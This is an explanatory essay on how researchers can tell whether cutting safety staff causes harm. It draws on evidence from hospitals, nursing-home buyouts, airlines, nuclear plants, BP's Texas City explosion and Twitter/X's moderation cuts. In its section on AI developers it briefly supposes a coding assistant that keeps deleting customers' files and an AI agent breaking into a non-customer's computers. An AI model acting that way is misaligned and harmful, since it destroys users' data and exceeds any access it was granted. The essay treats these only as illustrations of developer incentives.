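Researchers usually check whether the groups moved together in earlier years. Wang, Sant'Anna and colleagues (2026) explain in *Omitted Variable Bias in Difference-in-Differences Designs* that this isn't enough, because two groups can move in parallel before a change and diverge afterwards for an unrelated reason. Sometimes the groups fail the check. In the paper's example, a simple comparison suggests that minimum wage rises in 2007 cut teenage employment by 2.77 percent, but the groups had already diverged by 3.9 percent the year before.

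They propose reporting how strong an unmeasured factor would have to be to overturn the result. Such a factor creates bias only if it affects both which companies cut staff and how harm changes over time. Financial trouble could easily affect both, since a struggling company may lay people off and also accept riskier advertisers.

*The Effect of Police Layoffs on Crime* (Piza and Chillar, 2020) makes an unusually good comparison between Newark and Jersey City, the two largest cities in New Jersey. The recession left both short of money, and officials in both considered police layoffs. Newark dismissed 13 percent of its force in late 2010, while Jersey City avoided layoffs. Crime trends in the two cities had not differed significantly beforehand, though they might have diverged even without the layoffs. A researcher studying technology companies would be lucky to find two this similar that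 both came close to making the same cut.

Online platforms also affect each other, because users can move between them. *Control-Theoretic Content Moderation* (2026) notes that restrictions and bans on Reddit may push bad behaviour elsewhere. If abusive users leave a well-staffed platform for one that has cut its moderators, harm falls at the first and rises at the second. A difference-in-differences comparison then counts the same abuse twice, although the total hasn't changed.

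When no single company makes a good comparison, a researcher can blend several into a "synthetic control", weighting them so that the blend tracks the company being studied as closely as possible before the cut. *Using Synthetic Controls* (Abadie, 2021) describes a study of how German reunification affected West Germany's economy. To estimate how West Germany would have fared without reunification, the study used a blend of 42 percent Austria, 22 percent the United States, and smaller shares of Japan, Switzerland and the Netherlands.

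Abadie's conditions for using the method are hard to meet here. The companies in the blend must not have made a similar cut, but many large technology companies have cut safety staff since 2022. The effect must also be large compared with how much the outcome usually varies. If employees start leaving when they first hear rumours of layoffs, the researcher should date the cut from the rumours.

To test whether the result could be chance, researchers repeat the analysis as if each comparison company in turn had made the cut, then check whether the real company's result stands out. Lei and Sudijono note in *Inference for Synthetic Controls via Refined Placebo Tests* (2024) that with N companies, the p-value from this test cannot be lower than 1/N. With ten platforms, the lowest possible p-value is 0.10. Reaching the usual 0.05 threshold requires at least 20, and there probably aren't 20 comparable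 platforms, let alone 20 comparable AI developers.

Lei and Sudijono offer a refined test with finer steps, but its basic guarantee assumes that every company was equally likely to make the cut. *Honest Inference for Synthetic Controls with Imperfect Fit* (2026) warns that tests of this kind fail when the treated unit is unlike the ones in the blend, and a company that has just changed owners and fired half its staff is almost by definition unlike the others.

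### Comparing languages or regions within one company

If a company cuts its Portuguese moderators by half and its French ones by a tenth, a researcher can compare how harm changes in the two languages. The company's ownership, finances and written rules are the same for both, so they can't explain a difference unless they affect the languages unequally. Twitter's uneven regional cuts are an obvious case to study. If harm rises most where the cuts were deepest, across a dozen languages, other explanations become hard to defend.

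This seems the most promising design for social platforms, but companies don't choose where to cut at random. They may spare countries with strict regulators, or cut where they think automation works well. An election or a war can also raise harm in one language but not in others. The starting levels may differ too. *Auditing the Compliance and Enforcement of Twitter's Advertising Policy* (2023) found significant differences between languages in how Twitter moderated adult advertisements. If starting levels differ, the analyst must again choose between adding and multiplying.

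Comparing languages also misses any harm that a cut causes equally in all of them. If the company cuts the engineers who maintain a filter for all languages, safety can get worse across the whole platform while the differences between languages stay the same.

### Why cuts and harm can move together anyway

Staff cuts usually coincide with other changes, which makes their effects hard to isolate. The social network Parler made its moderation rules stricter when it came back online after a shutdown. *Impact of Stricter Content Moderation on Parler's Users' Discourse* (2023) found less toxic language afterwards and attributed the drop to the new rules. But the researchers had 24.2 million posts from before the change and only 9.7 million from after it, and some of the most abusive users may not have returned. Similarly, when a layoff coincides with a takeover, a study can estimate the combined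 effect of all the changes, but not how much of it came from the lost staff.

A change in moderation can cause users to leave. Cima, Tessa and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the heterogeneous effects of a massive content moderation intervention via Difference-in-Differences*, studied a mass ban of Reddit communities. They found that 15.6 percent of the affected users abandoned the platform, while those who stayed became 4.1 percent less toxic overall. A staff cut might instead drive away the targets of abuse, and the platform would then record fewer complaints because the people who complained had left.

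Incidents can also affect staffing, because companies hire safety staff after scandals. Companies with larger safety teams may therefore also have had more incidents. Similarly, cities send more police to places where crime is rising, which, as City Journal explains, led early researchers to conclude wrongly that more police increased crime.

To show that a staff cut caused harm, researchers can look for staffing changes that happened for reasons unrelated to safety. In *More COPS, Less Crime*, Mello (2018) studied a US government programme that gave police hiring grants to cities whose applications scored above a cutoff. Cities above the cutoff gained officers relative to those below it, partly for reasons that had little to do with how crime was about to change. Mello found that the extra police reduced crime. Technology companies have no such grant programme, but a hiring freeze that begins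 when some teams have unfilled posts and others are fully staffed might allow a similar comparison.

Harm may also appear months or years after a cut. At the invented chatbot company that dropped its filter test, it took months. A researcher who stops looking after six months may miss the harm, while one who waits five years will have to separate the effects of the cut from those of everything else that happened in the meantime.

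A fair study has to list the staff cuts, including the forgotten ones, before looking at the outcomes. Suppose 40 companies cut safety staff and the cuts have no effect. With a 5 percent two-sided test, about one of the 40 will still show a statistically significant increase in harm by chance. Journalists will write about that company, and researchers will want to study it.

### Measuring something more frequent than harm

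Serious incidents are rare, but a large platform answers many abuse reports every day. Suppose it normally answers 90 percent of them within 24 hours. To detect a fall to 85 percent, with the same power and significance level as in the earlier calculation, a researcher needs only about 700 reports from before the cut and 700 from after.

Prevalence takes more work to measure but is closer to harm. *Community Standards Enforcement Report, November 2020* (Rosen, 2020) estimated that hate speech made up 0.10 to 0.11 percent of content views on Facebook. At 0.1 percent, a random sample of 23,500 views would contain about 23.5 views of hate speech, so a researcher could detect a doubling by comparing samples of that size from before and after a staff cut. Labelling each sample would take about 65 hours at ten seconds a view. Detecting a 20 percent rise would take about 431,000 views per period,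 or roughly 1,200 hours of labelling for each, which a large company could easily afford.

Time to detection is another useful measure, for example how many days the remaining staff take to find a broken filter.

These measures don't show how much harm follows. Doubling the response time might not double the injuries, since the slow answers might all concern spam. Researchers have to establish the connection separately, for example by following a sample of users whose reports waited a long time. Companies also calculate most of these figures themselves and sometimes revise them. Meta's *Corrections and adjustments* lists changes to past figures on both prevalence and content removed, so researchers need to save each version as the company publishes it. Otherwise, they could mistake a revision for an effect of the cut.

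### Estimating harm that never happened

Safety staff who do their job well may leave no visible evidence of it. The harm they prevent is the difference between the harm that would have occurred without them and the harm that did occur. Nobody can observe the first, counterfactual quantity, but researchers can estimate it in several ways.

The most direct method is for a company to plant posts that it knows break the rules and check how many its moderators catch. Suppose they catch 90 percent of the planted posts and remove 9,000 real rule-breaking posts in a month. If the real posts are as easy to catch as the planted ones, users posted about 10,000, and about 1,000 stayed up. Suppose the catch rate then falls to 75 percent after a staff cut. If users still post 10,000 a month, about 2,500 now stay up.

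The result depends on how closely the planted posts resemble real ones, and determined abusers disguise their posts carefully. Moderators may also learn to recognise the tests. Some material, such as images of child abuse, is illegal to possess, so researchers cannot simply plant it. Outsiders who run such tests without permission may break the platform's terms, and they risk showing harmful posts to real users.

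A staggered rollout gives a more direct estimate of harm. A company introduces a new safeguard in some regions before others, in random order, and compares the regions that have it with those still waiting. It can stagger a planned cut in the same way. The objection is that some users have to wait for protection that the company already believes in. The delay is easiest to defend when the company could not have launched everywhere at once, and hardest when the safeguard protects against a risk to life.

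A company can also withhold an existing safeguard from a small random group of users, as long as the worst likely outcome is mild. Turning off a spam filter for one user in a thousand would show how much spam the filter stops and how much that spam bothers people. The company would learn little from this about its safeguards against suicide or terrorism, which would be indefensible to withhold. To test those, it can replay old conversations through weakened filters in a test environment. This exposes no users, but it can't show what the users would have done next.

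Finally, companies can record near misses, in which something went wrong but a person or a safeguard stopped it before it caused harm. If investigators note who noticed each problem, they can see how often safety staff caught what other safeguards had missed. But some near misses would have caused no harm anyway, so counting them all overstates the harm prevented. A company that cuts the staff who write these records may also lose the records.

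### The study that would settle the question

A convincing study would start before the cut. For example, a platform that plans to reduce moderation in 12 languages over two years could draw lots to choose the six languages it reduces in the first year. If the company will make all the cuts anyway, choosing the order by lot need not hurt more people than any other order. It also removes the suspicion that managers cut first where they expected the least trouble.

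There are 924 ways to choose six languages from 12, so the test of whether the result could be chance would have finer steps than in a comparison between ten companies. The lottery would also give every language an equal chance of going first. But with only 12 languages, a war or an election in one of them could still hide a moderate effect, so researchers should repeat the study at several companies.

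Before the first cut, the researchers would publish the outcomes they plan to measure, their method of analysis, and the size of effect that would change their minds. They might, for example, count an increase in prevalence of more than 20 percent as harm. They could report that the cut was safe only if the whole range of plausible estimates lay below 20 percent. Without such a rule, a study too small to detect harm could be mistaken for evidence that the cut was safe.

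The main outcome would be prevalence, which outside reviewers would measure by labeling random samples of posts without knowing whether each post came from before or after a cut. Detecting a doubling from 0.1 percent would take at least 47,000 views per group in each period, roughly twice as many as a simple before–after comparison, because the study would compare the change in two groups of languages. The researchers would also plant test cases to check whether moderators were catching less. They would follow serious incidents for at least three years, but should expect too few for a firm answer.

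They should also look for effects where there should be none. *The health impact of Scotland's Baby Box Scheme* repeated its analysis with false start dates 8, 16, 24 and 48 weeks before and after the real one. It also examined outcomes that the scheme could not have affected but that were likely to have the same biases. For a platform that cut moderators, billing complaints might be such an outcome. If those rise after the moderators leave, the cause is probably something broader, such as a surge in new users.

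The company would have to release, to the researchers if not to the public:

- weekly hours of safety work by function and language, including contractors
- the dates of every layoff, and of the first internal discussion of it
- exposure by language, in views or active users
- random samples of content from before and after the cut, including posts that the company later deleted
- every version of its past safety figures, with the definitions it used at the time
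- a dated list of changes to rules, ownership, ranking algorithms and automated filters
- abuse reports, response times, near misses and serious incidents, including those it has not made public

An AI developer would be harder to study this way, because one small team may test every model in every language, so a cut could affect all the testing at once. Outsiders could instead plant known faults in test versions of a model before and after a cut, and count how many the staff find. They wouldn't have to wait for a user to get hurt. If the staff found 36 of 40 faults before the cut and 24 of 40 afterwards, chance would be unlikely to explain the drop.

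## What have hospitals, airlines and industrial plants shown?

Hospitals record how many patients they treat and how many die, and airlines record how many flights they make, but few technology companies publish anything comparable. Health researchers and economists have used the hospital and airline records to study what happens when an organisation has too few people, or too little money, to work safely.

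### Nurses and patient deaths

Nurses are partly safety staff, because they watch patients and call for help when one gets worse. In a keynote printed in *European Academy of Nursing Science 2016 Summer Conference* (2016), Walter Sermeus described a project with data from more than 33,000 nurses in 500 European hospitals. One in four nurses said they lacked the time to watch their patients properly. For each extra patient per nurse, the likelihood that a patient died within 30 days of admission was 7 percent higher.

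The project's main study of deaths, which Aiken and colleagues published in 2014, covered only surgical patients. About 1.2 percent of them died, according to *The impact of nurse staffing levels and nurse's education on patient mortality*. At that rate, a 7 percent increase means about 8 extra deaths per 10,000 patients. By the sample-size formula in the previous section, a hospital comparing its death rates before and after a change would need about 3,300 deaths from before the change, or some 276,000 surgical patients, to detect a difference this small. Researchers therefore pool data from many hospitals.

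The main problem with the study is that it compares different hospitals, and a hospital that can afford more nurses may also have better surgeons and newer equipment. *Consensus Development Project (CDP)* describes a 2014 review of 35 nurse staffing studies for NICE, the body that issues clinical guidance in England. The reviewers found strong evidence linking fewer nurses to more deaths and falls, but almost all the studies compared different hospitals at a single point in time, so pooling them won't remove any bias they share.

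*Association Between Nurse Staffing Coverage and Patient Outcomes*, a study of 183,085 patients at eight Catalan hospitals in 2016 and 2017, gives some idea of how large the bias could be. Patients who got more than 90 percent of the nursing hours they needed had a 59 percent lower risk of death than the rest (risk ratio 0.41, 95 percent interval 0.37 to 0.45). But healthier patients need fewer hours, so the same number of nurses covers more of their needs, and these patients are less likely to die anyway. More nurses may well have saved lives, but it is hard to believe that they would have prevented more than half the deaths.

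A better approach compares each ward with its own usual staffing. *Cost-effectiveness of eliminating hospital understaffing by nursing staff* analyses 626,313 admissions to 185 units at four hospital trusts. A day counted as understaffed if registered nurses provided less care than the ward's average. Each understaffed day in a patient's first five raised the hazard of death (roughly, the risk of dying at any given moment) by 7.9 percent, with a 95 percent interval of 7.0 to 8.9 percent. If the effects multiply, a patient whose first five days were all understaffed faced a hazard about 46 percent higher (1.079⁵ ≈ 1.46).

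Permanent differences between hospitals can't easily explain this result, and the interval is narrow enough to make chance an unlikely explanation. But a bad week for flu could fill a ward with unusually sick patients and overload its nurses at the same time. The researchers adjusted for other factors, though hospital records may not capture everything that affects how sick a patient is.

Laws that set minimum nurse numbers offer another test, because they change staffing at hospitals that might not have chosen to change it. *The Effect of Nurse Staffing on Patient Outcomes in Acute Care Hospitals* cites evidence that after legislation raised staffing, patients left hospital sooner and fewer were readmitted or died. Such a study measures the effect of adding nurses, even if it includes comparison hospitals that the law didn't affect. The effect of removing nurses could be larger if the most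 experienced leave first, or smaller if managers cut where the work is lightest.

Together, the nursing studies are good evidence that having too few nurses causes patient deaths. The true effect is probably much closer to the European and ward-level estimates than to the Catalan one.

### Nursing homes after a buyout

A change of owner can show what happens when a whole organisation comes under pressure to cut costs. Private equity firms buy companies, often with borrowed money, and aim to sell them at a profit. *Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare* (Gupta, Howell and colleagues, 2024) studied American nursing homes bought by these firms and found that their ownership raised patients' mortality by 11 percent.

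NBER's *How Patients Fare When Private Equity Funds Acquire Nursing Homes*, a summary of an earlier version of the study, describes records for more than 7 million patients of Medicare, the American public insurance programme mainly for older people. The researchers counted deaths during the stay and in the following 90 days. According to Better Care Playbook's *Does Private Equity Investment in Healthcare Benefit Patients*, the earlier version covered over 12,400 for-profit homes, including 1,674 that private equity firms had bought.

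Investors don't choose nursing homes at random, so Gupta and colleagues used difference-in-differences to compare how outcomes changed within each home. Patients' choice of home could also bias the results. Homes took in lower-risk patients after a buyout, which would have hidden part of any rise in deaths.

To deal with this, the researchers based their estimate on the differences in ownership that could be explained by how far patients lived from each nursing home. People tend to choose a home nearby, so two equally frail patients may end up in different homes only because of their addresses. The method works if living near a home that private equity owns affects a patient's chances of survival only by making the patient more likely to go there. It could fail if, for example, investors tended to buy in areas where hospitals were getting worse.

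Staffing hours fell by 3 percent after the buyouts, according to Better Care Playbook. That drop seems too small to explain an 11 percent rise in deaths. *The impact of nurse staffing levels and nurse's education on patient mortality* gives a figure of 10.8 patients per nurse in Belgium. One more patient per nurse there would reduce each patient's share of nursing time by about 8 percent. The European study linked an extra patient per nurse to 7 percent more deaths. If nursing homes followed the same pattern, which is a big assumption, a 3 percent cut in staffing hours would raise deaths by only 2 or 3 percent.

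Other changes would have to account for the rest. Gupta and colleagues also found that compliance with care standards declined, and in the earlier version patients became 50 percent more likely to receive antipsychotic drugs, which doctors generally avoid giving to older people. The study is therefore strong evidence about the effects of the buyout as a whole, but weaker evidence about the effects of losing staff.

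### When money runs short

Airline accidents are hard to hide, so airlines are a good place to test whether financial trouble affects safety. Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, followed 35 large American airlines between 1957 and 1986, though not all of them for the whole period. She compared each airline's accidents with its previous year's operating margin (profit before interest and tax as a share of revenue). Accidents cost money, so a low margin in the same year could be a result of accidents rather than a cause.

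A margin 7.6 percentage points (one standard deviation) higher was associated with 7.4 percent fewer accidents. At the accident rate of the early 1980s, that meant 3.17 accidents per million departures instead of 3.42. The 95 percent interval runs from about 15 percent fewer accidents to a slight increase, so this estimate alone could be due to chance.

The relationship was stronger when Rose compared each airline only with itself in other years, so it probably does not arise because some managers are good at both profit and safety. At small airlines, each extra percentage point of margin went with 2.8 percent fewer accidents (interval 0.9 to 4.6). At large ones, the interval ran from 1.8 percent fewer to 0.5 percent more. Rose suggests that the groups may differ because large airlines can raise money more easily or because the regulator watches them more closely, but the difference could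 also be due to chance.

Rose also looked at hazardous events that stopped short of an accident. Airlines reported about 29 times as many of these as accidents, which made the statistics more precise, but the counts again depended on how fully airlines reported. Higher profits went with fewer reports at small airlines but more reports at large ones, where the increase might mean more danger or more honest reporting. International flights had almost no reported events, and Rose thinks poor reporting was at least part of the reason.

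Later research suggests that poorer airlines are not always more dangerous. BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines' profitability and their accident rates* describes a study of 133 American airlines between 1990 and 2007. Airlines were safest when they were doing either much better or much worse than in the recent past. An accident became 7 percent less likely for every 10 percent an airline's results were above or below its profit goal. The researcher, Madsen, doubted that managers consciously traded safety for a target. But if he is right about the pattern, a company just short of its target may be more dangerous than one in obvious financial trouble.

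Worker injuries also rise when money is tight. Cohn and Wardlaw (2016), in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, found higher injury rates at companies with more debt and after drops in cash flow. Rates fell after cash flow improved, so the evidence does not come only from failing companies. The data came from an annual US Bureau of Labor Statistics survey (Carrier Management, 2016). Employers supply the survey's figures, so if those in financial trouble leave out more injuries, the real effect is larger than measured.

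Lenders can add to the pressure to cut costs. Many loans set financial conditions, and breaking one gives the lender more power over the company's decisions. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) reports that workplace safety got worse after such breaches and attributes this to lenders' demands for cost cuts. But a breach usually follows bad business, so researchers have to separate the lender's influence from the effects of the company's financial trouble.

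Yet safety can also get worse when business is booming. *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety* (Charles, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) studied American metal mines, which cannot control the world price of metal. When prices rose, injuries and breaches of safety rules increased substantially. Stopping work to make a mine safer costs more when each hour of digging earns more. But when an event gave mines extra cash without making each hour of digging more valuable, injuries fell.

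These studies measure profits, debt, cash or prices, and none tracks the people who lost their jobs. They make it plausible that a company under financial pressure will cut safety too far, but they don't show how much of the harm comes from losing staff.

### The nuclear plants that became safer

After the United States restructured its electricity markets, price-regulated utilities sold around half of the country's commercial nuclear reactors to independent companies. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would neglect safety to make more money. Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, used difference-in-differences to compare the reactors that were sold with those that weren't. Safety improved on various measures after the sales, and the reactors also generated more electricity.

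One explanation is how the old owners made money. *Unbundling the Atom* (Benson 2019) explains that regulators often let a monopoly earn a set return on the money it has prudently invested. Its profit then depends little on how well it runs its plants, so managers can get away with neglect. The independent companies had to earn their money by selling electricity. If a 1,000-megawatt reactor sells power at $40 per megawatt-hour, each day out of service costs its owner $960,000 in sales, so fixing a worn pump before it forces a shutdown is good business. Hausman (2011), an earlier version of the paper, reports the argument that companies would "work hard to avoid costly plant shutdowns".

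This is the best evidence here against the simple claim that cost pressure makes companies dangerous. The sales gave owners a reason to save money, but also a reason to keep the equipment working. However, Hausman's results are weak evidence about the chance of a meltdown. If 50 reactors ran for ten years without one, the upper bound under the rule of three would be 0.6 percent per reactor per year, or about one meltdown every three years across all 50. An owner could reduce the ordinary faults that interrupt production while doing nothing about a much rarer disaster. In an article for the London School of Economics, Hausman (2014) also warned that the reactors were ageing and that some might struggle to stay profitable in the longer run, which could change their owners' incentives.

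The cost of a shutdown can also make a plant less safe. An owner can avoid shutdowns by maintaining the plant well, or by keeping it running when something needs repair, as BP did at its refinery in Texas City, Texas.

### Texas City

On 23 March 2005, workers at the refinery restarted a distillation tower after a month of maintenance. They pumped flammable liquid into it for more than three hours while the valve that should have let liquid out stayed closed. The tower was 170 feet tall, but its level gauge covered only part of the bottom 9 feet. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), the liquid had reached 158 feet by 1:04 p.m., but the control system showed 7.9 feet. A separate high-level alarm did not go off.

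Liquid overflowed into a pipe at the top, forced open the relief valves and shot out of a vent stack. It formed a cloud of vapour, which an idling pickup truck probably ignited at 1:20 p.m. The explosion and fires killed 15 contractors and injured 180 others. The dead had been working in or near temporary trailers, some as close as 121 feet from the drum below the stack.

Spending at the Texas City refinery had been falling for years when BP took it over in the 1999 merger with Amoco. Capital spending fell by 84 percent between 1992 and 2000, and maintenance spending fell by 41 percent over much of the same period. After the merger, BP told its refineries to cut fixed costs by 25 percent. The manager of one refinery thought this unsafe and refused to make the full cut, but Texas City came close to making it. It cut spending on inspection and maintenance staff, supervisors, training courses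 and fire drills. The central training department shrank from 28 people to eight.

BP also broke up Amoco's central process safety group. Process safety means preventing fires, explosions and chemical releases, rather than falls and other everyday accidents. After the explosion, at the Chemical Safety Board's urging, BP set up an independent panel under James Baker, a former US secretary of state. The panel found that the reorganisation had left "a number of weak process safety voices" with little influence over strategic decisions.

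These cuts affected the start-up in several ways. Managers knew that the level gauge, a pressure valve and a sight glass for checking the level by eye weren't working properly, but went ahead without repairs. BP had no qualified supervisor present and had not assigned a second control-room operator, although a staffing review had recommended one for every start-up. The operators had worked 12-hour shifts for at least 29 days in a row and were probably exhausted. In the previous five years, the liquid had risen above the gauge's range in more than three quarters of start-ups, and nobody had acted on it.

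Meanwhile, in July 2004, the refinery reported its "best ever" recordable injury rate to a senior BP executive. This rate is the number of injuries and illnesses per 100 full-time workers a year. BP's version included deaths but gave each the same weight as any other recordable injury. In September 2004, hot water and steam burned three workers, two of whom died, and the accident counted as three recordable injuries in the rate.

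Injury rates were such a poor guide to explosion risk because injuries and explosions have different causes. Better boots and handrails prevent falls but don't stop a tower from overflowing. Explosions are also too rare to affect the injury rate in most years. Suppose a refinery with 1,800 workers has 18 recordable injuries a year, and neglected repairs double its annual chance of an explosion from 1 to 2 percent. On average, the refinery will still have no explosion in 98 years out of 100, and in each of those years it will report about 18 injuries, as before.

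The growing danger did show up in other figures. Leaks and other releases from equipment rose from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004, according to the Baker panel. Over the same period, the share of process safety tasks that staff completed fell from 95 to 79 percent. The process safety manager said the decline had begun after BP stopped counting these tasks towards bonuses in 2003. The bonus scheme then weighted cost leadership at 50 percent and safety at 10 percent, and it measured safety only by the injury rate.

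Workers at BP's Texas City refinery knew before the explosion that conditions there were dangerous. Consultants surveyed 1,080 employees in late 2004 and found "an exceptional degree of fear of catastrophic incidents". Employees told them that dangerous conditions persisted because "the unit cannot come down now". A business plan dated eight days before the explosion included a warning that someone would probably be killed at the refinery within 12 to 18 months. Two days later, the refinery's manager told supervisors that the year's safety performance so far "may be the best ever". BP's senior executives had considered intervening but held back because injury rates had improved.

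BP disputed the role of the budget cuts, saying its own investigation had not identified earlier budget decisions as a critical factor or immediate cause, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Federal probe cites budget cuts for BP plant blast*. Some evidence supports BP's position. The dangerous vent system dated from the 1950s, and Amoco had replaced parts of it in 1997 without connecting it to a flare, which would have burned off the escaping vapour. BP had also raised maintenance spending by a third in 2003 and 2004, although much of the increase paid for breakdowns. Investigators who start from an explosion will also find warnings that other refineries may have ignored without exploding. The Baker panel found serious process safety problems at all five of BP's American refineries.

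In 2002, more than two years before the fatal explosion, a BP analysis had already found that the refinery's problems were "clearly linked to the reduction in maintenance spending over the last decade". Nobody can say whether the tower would still have overflowed with a full training department and working gauges, but the cuts very probably made an overflow more likely.

### What carries over to software and AI

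The nursing studies are most relevant to people who respond to harm as it happens, such as moderators and staff who answer abuse reports. If half of them leave, someone in danger may wait longer for help that same day. The size of the effect may be very different from that in hospitals, because software can take over some of a moderator's work more easily than a nurse's physical care of patients. The studies don't show whether TikTok's automated moderation makes up for the staff the company cut, but they are a reason to check.

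Researchers and testers at an AI developer are more like the refinery's inspectors and trainers than like hospital nurses. Nobody gets hurt on the day they leave, because the equipment or the model keeps working. The Texas City refinery had deep cuts in the 1990s and exploded in 2005. That is believable evidence of how such cuts can lead to disaster, but one refinery can't show how often they do. The nursing studies are much larger, but they can't show this either, because they cover patients who were in hospital while nurses were missing, not harm that comes years later.

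AI developers are also too few for a study like Rose's. She had 726 airline-years of data, and her main estimate could still have been due to chance. Ten AI developers that published comparable figures for five years would provide only 50 developer-years. Developers also lack a common measure of exposure. Flight departures are roughly comparable across airlines, but one AI run might answer a question about cooking and another might spend hours changing a company's code. It is also harder to compare an AI developer before and after a staff cut than a reactor before and after a sale. The reactor is much the same machine afterward, but the developer may release a more capable model a few months after the cut.

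The findings about incentives in these industries may apply to AI better than the numbers do. A coding assistant that keeps deleting its customers' files will lose those customers, so even a developer with little interest in safety has a reason to fix it. The nuclear evidence suggests that cost pressure might do little harm when failures drive customers away. But if an AI agent breaks into the computers of someone who isn't a customer, the developer may lose no sales. A developer can also become less careful without being short of money, because a delay loses more revenue when each week of sales is worth more, as it does at a mine when metal prices are high.

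Good figures on common problems can mislead people about AI safety for the same reason they did at Texas City. A developer might halve the rate of rude or mildly harmful answers while dropping its tests for whether a model can help design a weapon. Complaints would fall, and managers might believe the company had become safer. Outsiders would learn more by checking whether the developer still runs those tests and how many of the faults it finds remain unfixed.

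Outsiders could also ask what the company checked before making the cut. BP's refinery had a procedure for reviewing changes in staffing and organisation, but did not use it for the budget cuts and staff reductions that weakened process safety. After the explosion, the U.S. Chemical Safety Board (2007) called on the federal workplace safety regulator to make refineries and chemical plants assess the safety effects of downsizing and budget cuts. A technology company could make a similar assessment before a layoff by listing each safety task the departing staff perform, naming who will take it over, and testing whether that person can do it.

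## What happened at social platforms that cut safety staff?

Twitter, now called X, is the best-documented case, because a regulator made the company disclose which safety staff it had cut. Elon Musk completed his purchase of Twitter on 27 October 2022. In June 2023 Australia's eSafety Commissioner, the country's online safety regulator, sent the company a legal notice with questions about how it dealt with online hate. Until then X had given only estimates of its staff losses, according to eSafety's *Report reveals the extent of deep cuts to safety staff*. Its answers to the notice included these figures:

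| | October 2022 | May 2023 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All safety staff | 4,062 | 2,849 | −30% |
| Safety engineers | 279 | 55 | −80% |
| Moderators employed by the company | 107 | 51 | −52% |
| Contract moderators | 2,613 | 2,305 | −12% |

Twitter's overall cut of 30 percent looks moderate mainly because the company kept most of its contract moderators. The total probably includes them, and if so, they made up nearly two thirds of the safety staff in October 2022. The rest of the safety staff fell from 1,449 people to 544, a cut of 62 percent.

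X kept one in five of its safety engineers. A platform that loses its engineers but keeps its moderators can still answer complaints for months while its automatic safeguards steadily worsen.

The cuts also varied by region. Safety staff fell by 45 percent in Asia-Pacific. Public policy staff, who deal with governments and community groups, fell by 78 percent worldwide and to zero in Australia. At least one safety function stopped when the Australian staff left. X told eSafety that it had not formally engaged with any organisation representing Australia's First Nations between then and May 2023, although it had worked with many of them before.

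As of May 2023, Twitter also had no automated tool designed to detect "pile-ons", in which many accounts abuse one person at once, and it ran no tests to reduce the risk that its recommendation systems would amplify hate. These are serious weaknesses, but they may have existed before the layoffs, since the company reported only its practices at that time.

X supplied all these figures. eSafety formally notified the company that it had failed to comply with the notice, because several of the answers it gave by the deadline were incorrect, significantly incomplete or irrelevant. X later provided some of the missing information. Still, a company has little reason to exaggerate cuts like these to a regulator, so the actual cuts are unlikely to have been much smaller.

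### How long users waited

X also disclosed that its median time to respond to user reports of hateful tweets rose from 10 hours before the takeover to 12 hours after it. For direct messages, the median rose from 16 hours to 28. About half of the responses to reports about direct messages therefore took longer than 28 hours, although eSafety's announcement said users waited "up to 28 hours".

The delay was also worse for direct messages because Twitter relied entirely on user reports to find hate in them. It had no filter that might catch an abusive sender while the victim's report waited in a queue.

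Incident counts can mislead when they cover periods of different lengths. X received about 865,000 reports from Australia in the 300 days before the takeover and 830,000 in the 216 days after it. The total fell by 4 percent, but reports per day rose by a third, from about 2,900 to 3,800.

That increase also makes it harder to attribute the slower responses to the staff cuts alone. The combined number of employed and contract moderators fell by only 13 percent. If reports rose by a third everywhere, each remaining moderator had about 54 percent more to handle (1.333 / 0.866). Without any cuts, each moderator's load would still have grown by 33 percent, so users might have waited longer anyway.

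On the other hand, the extra reports could be a result of the cuts. If the detection tools caught fewer hateful tweets after most of the engineers left, users would have seen and reported more of them. Australians may also have used Twitter more, or become more willing to complain about a platform that was constantly in the news. We can't separate these explanations using daily reports alone, or tell from two medians whether response times were already getting longer before October 2022.

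Even so, the response times are the best evidence that the cuts damaged a safety function, because they measure what moderators do and got worse when there were fewer moderators. They don't show how much harm the delays caused or whether moderators made good decisions.

### Hate speech before and after the takeover

*X under Musk's leadership* (Hickey, Fessler and colleagues, 2025) is the most careful count of hate speech on the platform. It covers English-language posts from January 2022 to 9 June 2023, around when Musk stepped down as chief executive. An earlier study with some of the same researchers had found that hate speech roughly doubled immediately after Musk bought the platform, but it covered only a few weeks. The new study was designed to test whether the increase lasted.

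The researchers collected posts from five random five-minute windows each day and kept those with at least one word from a list of hate terms. Many such posts aren't hateful, so the researchers scored each post with Perspective, a Google tool that estimates how toxic a text is. They dropped posts that scored below 0.7 for toxicity or above 0.3 for sexually explicit content.

They then checked the filter by reading random posts themselves. Clearly harmful posts rose from 44 of 100 before filtering to 91 of 100 after. Most of the remaining mistakes were posts criticising a slur, posts by people reclaiming a slur for their own group, and pornography.

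Hate posts averaged 2,179 a week before the purchase and 3,246 after it, a rise of about 50 percent. These averages are estimates scaled up from sampled minutes. To check whether people were posting more overall, Hickey and colleagues also counted posts containing the words "thing", "any" or "tell", which rose by only 8 percent. Hate posts therefore rose by about 38 percent relative to ordinary posts (1.49 / 1.08).

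The weekly estimates come from a fairly small sample. It covered 25 minutes of each day, or 1.7 percent, so the researchers were finding about 38 hate posts a week before the purchase and 56 after it. Over the whole period they found about 3,000, far more than the 280 or so needed to detect a 40 percent rise when incidents are independent. Hate posts aren't independent, because one news story can set off hundreds of them. But the rise remained when the researchers ignored reposts, and it was still 44 percent when they left out the worst week, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

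Filter errors are not a plausible explanation for the increase either. The researchers judged 91 percent of the filtered posts harmful but did not report separate figures for before and after the purchase. If the figure was 91 percent before, it would have had to fall to about 61 percent afterwards (2,179 × 0.91 / 3,246) for the true number of hate posts to have stayed flat. A drop that large seems unlikely because the word list and the threshold stayed the same.

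More seriously, people may have changed how they expressed hate. The method detects open slurs but misses coded language, which extremist groups use to get past moderators. If some users switched from codes to slurs because they no longer feared a ban, the count would rise by more than hate did. The data also come from Twitter's data interface, which generally returns only posts that are still up. The increase could therefore mean that people wrote more hate, that the company removed less of it, or both, and in each case the people targeted would be exposed to more of it.

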